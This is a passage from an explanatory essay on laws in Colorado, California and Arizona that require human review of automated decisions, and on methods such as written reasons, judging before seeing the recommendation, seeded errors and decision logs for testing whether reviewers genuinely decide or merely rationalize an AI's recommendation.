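An organisation that fails to rebut the presumption must tell a rejected person within 30 days what part the tool played, even if it did not discriminate or make a bad decision. On request, it must also offer human review, so far as that is commercially reasonable, by somebody with the authority to override the decision (Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026)). AI may not assist in this second review, which should prevent a machine from supplying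 the reasons again, but the reviewer can still defend the first outcome. The second Cigna doctor who considered van Terheyden's blood test had his file and found a new ground for the same refusal.

The law covers public benefits, but it may not apply to a benefits officer in Colorado. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has said the law does not apply to state and local governments. The loan officer at a private bank is a better example of someone it covers.

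Colorado will not enforce its ADMT Act immediately. As of 27 November, the adopted rules still needed a formal opinion from the Attorney General and publication before becoming final, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. The state cannot act against violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

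### Two tests in California

California's privacy regulations take effect for automated decisions on the same day as Colorado's law but are closer to the European model. They apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), they do not apply if the business's reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

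California and Colorado could treat the same loan officer differently. If she understands the software's recommendation, reads the applicant's bank statements and has the authority to approve the loan, California's regulations do not apply to her decision. In Colorado, the bank would still have to rebut the presumption that the recommendation influenced her. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different" in *A view from DC*.

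California's newer law, SB 947, concerns employees whom software has marked for discipline or dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The law's supporters had cases like Amazon's in mind. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that about 300 full-time workers at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. Amazon's lawyer had written that its system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". The company denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system.

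Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or concludes it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The reviewer may look at personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews, but she may instead use the same data that produced the output. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final text does not.

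A reviewer can satisfy the statute by checking only the data the software used, but checking other evidence as well could change the outcome of many cases. Suppose software recommends dismissing 100 warehouse workers because their scanners were idle too long, and 20 of the recommendations are wrong because the scanners were broken. A reviewer who checks only the scanner log will find the idle minutes in all 100 cases and corroborate every dismissal. If she also asks the workers' supervisors and learns of 15 of the 20 faults, the employer will dismiss 85 people, five of them wrongly.

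"Corroborate" is also an odd word for a safeguard against post hoc rationalization, because it means looking for support after seeing the outcome. A person who is good at finding support will nearly always succeed. Still, the statute requires more candor than most about how the decision was made. The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, so the worker can see that the software's output came before the manager's review. On request, the employer must also describe the worker's own data that the system used.

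An employer might try to avoid the notice by claiming that the software was only one consideration among several. But once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the statute requires the employer to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied. Workers cannot sue under the law themselves, though, as Robin Feldman of UC Law San Francisco told *The Guardian*, and the penalty is $500 for each violation. Placing the burden of proof on employers has little effect if they seldom have to meet it.

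### Independent medical judgment in Arizona

Since the end of June 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually before an insurer refuses a claim, or prior authorisation for treatment, as not medically necessary. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), the director must use "independent medical judgment" and cannot base the refusal on outside recommendations alone.

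The law does not mention AI, although an earlier version before the Arizona Legislature would have banned using AI to deny claims on medical grounds. The final wording is broader because it covers a director who copies a recommendation from either a nurse or a computer. But it also lets an insurer keep the software, as long as the director does more than agree with it.

Signing off on 50 denials in ten seconds would plainly break the rule that the review must be individual. It is less clear whether a director who opens each denial for half a minute complies. The law does not set a minimum time or require her to read the patient's records or note what she considered. "Independent medical judgment" ought to require reading the records, since a doctor can't judge whether a patient needs a test without knowing anything about the patient. But an insurer could argue that a diagnosis code and a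 treatment guideline were enough.

At about the same time, in September 2025, Arizona also stopped requiring medical directors to physically sign written denials of prior authorisation, although insurers must keep an internal record of who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. Patients still receive specific reasons. If the law on individual review works, they lose little, because a signature was never good evidence that the director had read the case.

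### Whether a practised rationalizer would pass

The tests look at overlapping facts about the reviewer, though few of them mention how long she took.

| Test | Authority and competence | Time | Material besides the output | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, under the 2018 guidelines and the Uber ruling | Both; Uber had not shown its staff's qualifications | No minimum | All relevant data; in Uber's case, the driver's side | The reviewer must have actual influence |
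| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Both, with training | No minimum | Whatever she needs to interpret the output | She must be able to override |
| UK, with the regulator's guidance | Both | No minimum | All input data and other factors | Routine agreement calls for proof of real assessment |
| Colorado's adopted rules | Both | As long as reasonably necessary | Substantial other information | Departing from the output is evidence of independence |
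| California's privacy regulations | Authority, and knowing how to use the output | No minimum | Any other relevant information | She must be able to change the decision |
| California's SB 947 | Not specified | No minimum | The system's own data may be enough | The employer may not use an output she finds wrong |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | A medical director | No minimum | More than a recommendation | Not specified |

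Suppose the loan officer sees "decline", decides to follow it and then spends ten minutes in the file. She has the training to read bank statements and the authority to approve the loan. She works out from the applicant's start date that he has been in his job for eight months, and writes a clear note explaining why that is too short. Her manager could show a regulator the note, the time she spent and the documents she opened.

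She would probably pass every test in the table that could apply to a bank. Colorado's would be the hardest, because its rules call for an *independent* review and she looked for reasons to support a conclusion she had already adopted. But the bank can prove how long she spent and which documents she reviewed, and it can offer her sincere statement that she reached her own view. The regulator would need evidence that she would have declined the loan whatever she had found.

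The laws are better at catching reviewers who lack the information, time or qualifications to decide for themselves. They would expose a doctor with no records and an Uber employee whose qualifications nobody can state. Green worries that oversight rules shield bad software from criticism, but this applies less to a rule that an organisation breaks by giving its reviewers no time or information. Such a rule can't identify the loan officer who spends her ten minutes looking for an excuse to agree with the software, but it still helps, because a reviewer with the file open may come across evidence that the software was wrong.

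However, her skill puts the applicant at a disadvantage. If the regulator in Colorado concludes from her note that the recommendation did not matter, the bank need not send him the state's notice about the software's part in his refusal, or offer him the second review without AI. He would still have a right under federal credit law to the principal reasons, but the bank would take those from her note too, which does not include his debts.

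## Ways to obtain and test genuine reasons

The loan officer who follows the AI's recommendation to decline and then writes a good note can satisfy most legal tests, because those tests rely on evidence she can produce after deciding. Her bank could instead change what happens before she decides, for example by hiding the recommendation until she has read the file. It could also test her on cases where it already knows the right answer.

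### Requiring a written justification

The simplest measure is to make reviewers write a reason each time they accept or reject a recommendation. Reviewers who have to give a reason may look for one, and notice when they can't find it. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this measure in a data science course at an American university.

Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to settle a question about teaching. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. One of the flawed suggestions cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted the possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure. All students saw a note that AI can make mistakes. In the main comparison of 129 students, 65 only had to accept or reject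 each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The fall in the first row is too large to be due to chance, but the other two differences could be. A third group of 62 students could accept all eight suggestions with one choice, and 32% of them did. Making students decide on each suggestion separately therefore seems to have had little effect unless they also had to explain themselves.

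The reasons students gave for accepting or rejecting the flawed suggestions, which Tao and colleagues analysed, were mostly shallow. Students who accepted a suggestion wrote things like "worth adding" or repeated its promised benefits. Those who rejected suggestions often called them unnecessary, and some gave exactly the same reason for all four. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory questioned whether it was true. Another 18 rejected it solely because it was irrelevant or contradicted their argument, reasons that would also have led them to reject a genuine counterargument.

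Requiring reasons can improve decisions even when the reasons are poor, because the benefit may come before the student writes anything. A student who has to give a reason must first read the suggestion, and may then reject it after a careful comparison but write only "I don't need it". Students who had to give reasons, and did not accept everything, typically spent about five minutes on their decisions, compared with two minutes in the other group. The worst explanations also come from wrong decisions, since a student who had examined a flawed suggestion properly would probably have rejected it.

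The experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect a flaw, though general suspicion should have made them reject more of the sound suggestions too. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a working system would produce, and the task was ungraded. Tao and colleagues did not check whether the revised proposals were better.

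A benefits office should therefore be careful about what it concludes from the notes officers write in its reasons boxes. Removing the box could let more errors through even if the notes are poor, and good notes may only show that the officer writes well. The box would probably stop helping if the software offered to fill it in, because the officer could then supply a reason without looking for one.

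### Forms that ask only for reasons to disagree

Many forms require reviewers to give an explanation only when they depart from the recommendation. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more figures, whether right or wrong, because rejecting one took extra work. Such forms also record no reasons when the reviewer agrees, and those are the decisions that most need checking.

Virginia's sentencing rules left an even larger gap, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* explains. If a nonviolent offender's risk score suggested an alternative to prison, the judge saw a ticked box. Judges had to justify any sentence outside the official guidelines, but the state had widened the guidelines to include the alternative, so they could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24%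 longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern appeared only when the researchers compared many cases, and judges did not have to explain it in the individual files.

Written reasons might not have reduced the disparity, since a judge can rationalize a harsh sentence as easily as a lenient one. But a defence lawyer could have compared the reasons across cases. If a benefits office can't require written reasons for every decision, it could require them for every refusal, whatever the software recommended. The extra work would then make officers more cautious about refusing claims, which is the more harmful outcome, rather than about disagreeing with the software.

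### When people learn that they must answer for a decision

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgments to someone else. People tended to think more self-critically if they learned of this requirement before forming an opinion and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. Those who learned of it after committing themselves tended to defend what they had already decided.

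An earlier experiment shows how much committing to a position matters. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected from the start to justify their opinions to another participant. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterwards. Coders scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7, giving 1 to thoughts that covered only one side of an issue and higher scores to thoughts that weighed competing considerations.

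| Expected audience | Thoughts first | Position first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to answer to a stranger made people consider more sides of an issue if they had not yet taken a position, and fewer if they had. The differences are modest, and more complex thinking is not necessarily more accurate. But an officer who clicks "refuse" before reaching the reasons box has already taken a position, even if she always knew that someone might read her reasons.

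An officer also knows her audience if her managers want her to agree with the software. People in the experiment who wrote their thoughts first stated more liberal positions when they expected a liberal listener and more conservative ones when they expected a conservative. Accountability can also lead managers to emphasise information that is acceptable to the people they answer to over the most accurate information, according to *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study. The officer would find it harder to write for her audience if whoever checked her decisions did not know what the software had recommended.

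Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) report that people tend to judge better when they are held accountable for how they reached a judgment, whereas accountability for the outcome has mostly negative effects. An office could ask an officer how she established that the £600 was income, instead of counting how many of her refusals were upheld on appeal. A practised rationalizer could still invent an answer, but it would have to be consistent with whatever record exists of her work.

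The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is encouraging but mixed. In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Telling an officer that she is accountable may add little if she already takes her responsibility seriously, or if she has no time to act on it.

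### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An office can also withhold the AI's recommendation until the officer has recorded her own judgment. This is "cognitive forcing", which interrupts a person's tendency to accept an answer without thinking about it. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people in 2021, including one in which participants decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion. People relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

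Having the officer judge the case before she sees the software's recommendation can produce unusually good evidence of her reasons. Suppose she reads the file and writes "pay, the £600 looks like a birthday present". The software then recommends refusal, and she signs a letter citing undeclared income. The record shows that the £600 did not persuade her until she saw the recommendation. She may have a good explanation, such as a second credit she had missed, but she has to provide it. If she had first written "refuse, undeclared income of £600", that reason could not have come from the recommendation.

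Later results suggest that cognitive forcing doesn't always improve decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice. Various measures, not only forcing, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Most participants were novices, so the results for trained officers could differ.

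Reading files first also takes time. If an officer needs 15 minutes per file, 2,000 claims would take 500 hours. The office might save time by giving her only the 190 claims that the software recommends refusing, which would take 47.5 hours. But she would soon realise that every file was a recommended refusal, so hiding the recommendation would achieve nothing. Adding 190 claims that the software recommends paying would disguise this but double the time to 95 hours.

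A busy officer could defeat the measure by typing "refuse" into the first box without reading anything, then waiting for the recommendation. A conscientious one might become too attached to her first view. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, warn of both dangers in their own proposal. Under it, an accountant would record an independent estimate, see the AI's output with links to its sources, verify it, and sign a conclusion explaining which advice she accepted or rejected. They have not tested whether accountants judge better this way. The experiment by Tetlock and colleagues suggests that people who take a position and expect to justify it look less hard for reasons against it. The office could reduce the pressure to defend a first judgment by treating it as provisional and never penalising an officer for changing it.

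Another design has the AI comment on the person's reasons instead of recommending an outcome. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people adjusted investment portfolios for a cautious 40-year-old, using two AI assistants. One had them first write down what they planned to do and why, then inserted its feedback into their text. The other recommended changes. Writing first led to slightly better portfolios but took more mental effort, and the recommendations gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred. With so few people, these results are only suggestive, but the first design leaves a useful record if the system keeps the text as it was before the feedback.

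The software could also present evidence for and against each possible outcome without recommending one, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as an alternative to judging first. The officer would then have no recommendation to defer to. But she would have a ready-made list of reasons for whichever outcome she prefers, so her letter would be no better as evidence of why she chose it.

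### Planting known errors

Unlike these measures, seeding errors, or deliberately inserting wrong recommendations, can show whether a particular officer would catch one. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a laboratory version in which 40 students flew simulated flights with an automated aid. The aid gave a wrong instruction at six of 100 events. Students knew that the aid was fallible and the other instruments were always right, yet on average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Students with the aid still performed better overall than those without it, so a poor score on seeded errors doesn't show that the software does more harm than good.

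Suppose the benefits office plants 20 wrong refusals among an officer's cases over several months. In ten of them, the software cites a £600 credit that does not appear in the bank statement. In the other ten, the credit is there, but so is a loan agreement showing that a friend was repaying the claimant. The office also picks out 20 recommended refusals that an independent auditor has found to be correct. It compares her with three imaginary colleagues:

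| Officer | Seeded errors rejected, out of 20 | Correct refusals rejected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| She checks the files | 12 | 1 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 4% of cases at random | about 1 | about 1 |
| Rejects half of all cases at random | 10 | 10 |

This test can easily be used to distinguish a careful officer from one who rejects 4% of cases at random, which was not possible with the agreement rate. The random officer would catch four or more of the 20 errors less than once in a hundred tries. The last row shows that the office also needs the correct refusals, because without them an officer who tosses a coin would look almost as good as one who reads the files.

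Twenty errors are too few to measure an officer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 12, her observed rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The office therefore should not rank her below a colleague who caught 14.

The kinds of error she misses are more informative than the total. Suppose she catches nine of the ten missing credits but only three of the ten loan repayments. She evidently looks for the credit, but often doesn't ask whether it counts as income. In the one case where she didn't notice that the credit was missing, she signed a letter saying the bank statement showed £600. She can't have found that figure there, so the reason must have come from the screen. The seven missed loans are weaker evidence of rationalization, because she may have seen the credit and sincerely refused because of it.

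A perfect score would show that she usually examines the files and is willing to reject a recommendation, so she is probably not rubber-stamping. It would not prove why she signed any particular refusal. The planted claims also have to look like real ones, with the same untidy scans and missing pages, or she may recognise them and check only those.

Airports already use seeded errors in live work. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real passengers' bags, then tells the screener that the image was a test. This gives screeners practice with something they would otherwise rarely see, which should help if people miss more of what is rare. It also means the test slightly overstates how well people normally perform. If 1,000 benefits cases contain 50 real errors, adding 20 cases with seeded errors raises the error rate from 5% to nearly 7%, and the officer may be more alert than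 usual.

Planting errors involves deceiving staff, though the office can tell them that tests take place without saying which cases are tests. Officers are more likely to accept this if managers use the results to improve training and workloads before using them for discipline. Inventing 20 convincing files at two hours each would take 40 hours, and an officer would need five hours to review them. The office could reuse the files for other officers as long as nobody discussed them with colleagues.

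The greatest danger of planting errors is that one takes effect. A benefits office can use fictitious claimants and block their letters from being sent. A hospital should not put a wrong dose in a real patient's record, because a nurse might act on it before anyone reveals the test. Simulated records, like those in Biro's experiment with the doctors' inbox, are safer. Even fictitious cases take up staff time that real claimants and patients need.

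### Swapping the output

An office can also test officers' reasons the way choice blindness experiments do. An officer records "pay", and an audit a week later shows her "refuse" as her own decision and asks her to explain it. If she defends the refusal from the file, she fails the audit. But an officer who handles 30 claims a day may have forgotten this one, and some people notice a swap and politely keep quiet. The audit form should therefore include a box for "this was not my decision". Even with that box, failing would show only that she can justify a decision she did not make, and the reasons in her original letter may still be true.

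Changing the recommendation before anyone decides is more informative. Suppose the office sends each of 100 closed files to two officers chosen at random, one of whom sees the recommendation "refuse" and the other "pay". If officers refuse 60 of the claims when they are marked "refuse" but only 25 of the same claims when they are marked "pay", then, chance aside, the recommendation changed the outcome in at least 35 cases. If only five of the 60 refusal letters mention the recommendation, at least about 30 omit it even though it changed the outcome.

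This is the counterfactual test applied to a group, and it has the same limits as the stocking experiment. The office can't tell which 30 letters are misleading, or whether their writers knew what had influenced them. It should use closed cases, because deliberately reversing a recommendation in an open case could make the claimant lose money.

### Asking what would have changed the decision

The officer herself can say which fact would have led her to decide differently. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* proposes that every important decision should include such a condition, stated so that someone else can test it. An officer who can't name anything that would have made her pay the claim may have rubber-stamped the recommendation.

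The proposed record has five parts. Applied to the refusal, they might read:

- *Options:* pay, refuse, or ask the claimant about the credit.
- *Choice:* refuse.
- *Reason:* a credit of £600 that he did not declare.
- *Confidence:* moderate, because the payer's name is unfamiliar.
- *What would change it:* evidence that the money was a loan repayment.

Someone who knows the rules can easily name the condition, so the answer alone proves little. The paper therefore suggests a test for AI agents. A second reader uses the record to predict whether changing a particular fact would change the choice. Someone then reruns the same model with that fact changed and compares the result with the prediction. They also change something that should not matter, to see whether the choice stays the same.

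The office can't have an officer repeat a decision from the same starting point, but it could give her a similar file some months later, with a loan agreement in it and the software still recommending refusal. If she refuses, the condition she recorded earlier looks false. But she may have changed her mind or had a good reason to distrust the agreement, so the office should ask her before drawing that conclusion. If she pays, the result gives some support to her stated condition, because she could have refused if it were false.

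Stating the grounds for a decision also lets colleagues correct it. In one software project described in the paper, a draft record included a recommendation to switch an option off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off since 2022, so the project withdrew the recommendation and kept the mistake in the record. The paper doesn't claim that the record caused the discovery. It also warns that a form becomes "a stamp with more boxes" when people fill it in and nobody checks it.

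### Logs and drafts

Most of these tests require extra work, but an office can collect some evidence automatically. A useful log would record when the recommendation appeared, when the officer opened each document, when she approved the decision and when she began writing her reasons. An auditor could then see, for example, that she approved a refusal at 10:02 but first opened the bank statement at 10:05.

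Logs are better at disproving an account than at confirming one. An officer can't have found a payment in a document that neither she nor anyone advising her had opened. But she can open a document without reading it, and the Beck experiment found almost no relation between time on the screen and accuracy. Once officers know about the log, some will open every document and leave it on the screen unread. Using the log to set productivity targets would make this worse and give officers a reason to resent the log.

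The office should keep the software's draft as well as the signed letter, as California now requires for police reports, so that an auditor can see what the officer changed. If she wrote down her own view before seeing the draft, that note is the most valuable document, and the final text should not overwrite it.

Keeping everything also creates risks. The records contain claimants' bank details, and they may expose an officer's doubts to a hostile lawyer. An officer who fears this will stop writing her doubts down. Limiting access to auditors and to claimants who dispute a decision would reduce these risks but not remove them.

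### What the signature says

A signature under "I have reviewed this decision" could follow any of the four ways of reaching the same letter. The form could ask the officer to choose the statement that applies:

- "I decided to refuse after reading the file and before seeing the software's recommendation."
- "I saw the recommendation first, then checked its grounds against the file before approving it."
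- "I approved the recommendation because I trust the software. I did not judge the merits of the claim."
- "I approved the recommendation first and found the grounds in this letter afterwards."

The last statement is accurate but embarrassing, and few officers will choose it if it counts against them. The office could make it useful by sending such cases back for a fresh decision without penalizing the officer. It could also check a sample of the statements against the log. If an officer chose the first statement but the recommendation was on her screen before she opened the file, she was mistaken or lying, and the office can ask her to explain.

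A declaration of honesty does not by itself make people honest. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that people gave more truthful information on a form if they signed such a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers failed to reproduce the effect in 2020, and the journal retracted the original paper in 2021 after others found signs of fabricated data. Moving or rewording a declaration is therefore unlikely to help much if an office never checks whether the declaration is true.

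An officer also has to be able to answer truthfully without being penalized. If the law or office policy requires her to judge every claim, choosing the third statement means admitting a breach, so she will choose the second. If the office may lawfully let officers defer on some kinds of claim, it should say which ones and accept the third statement for them. The claimant would then know that disproving the £600 may not be enough, and could ask the office to check what else the software had recorded about him.
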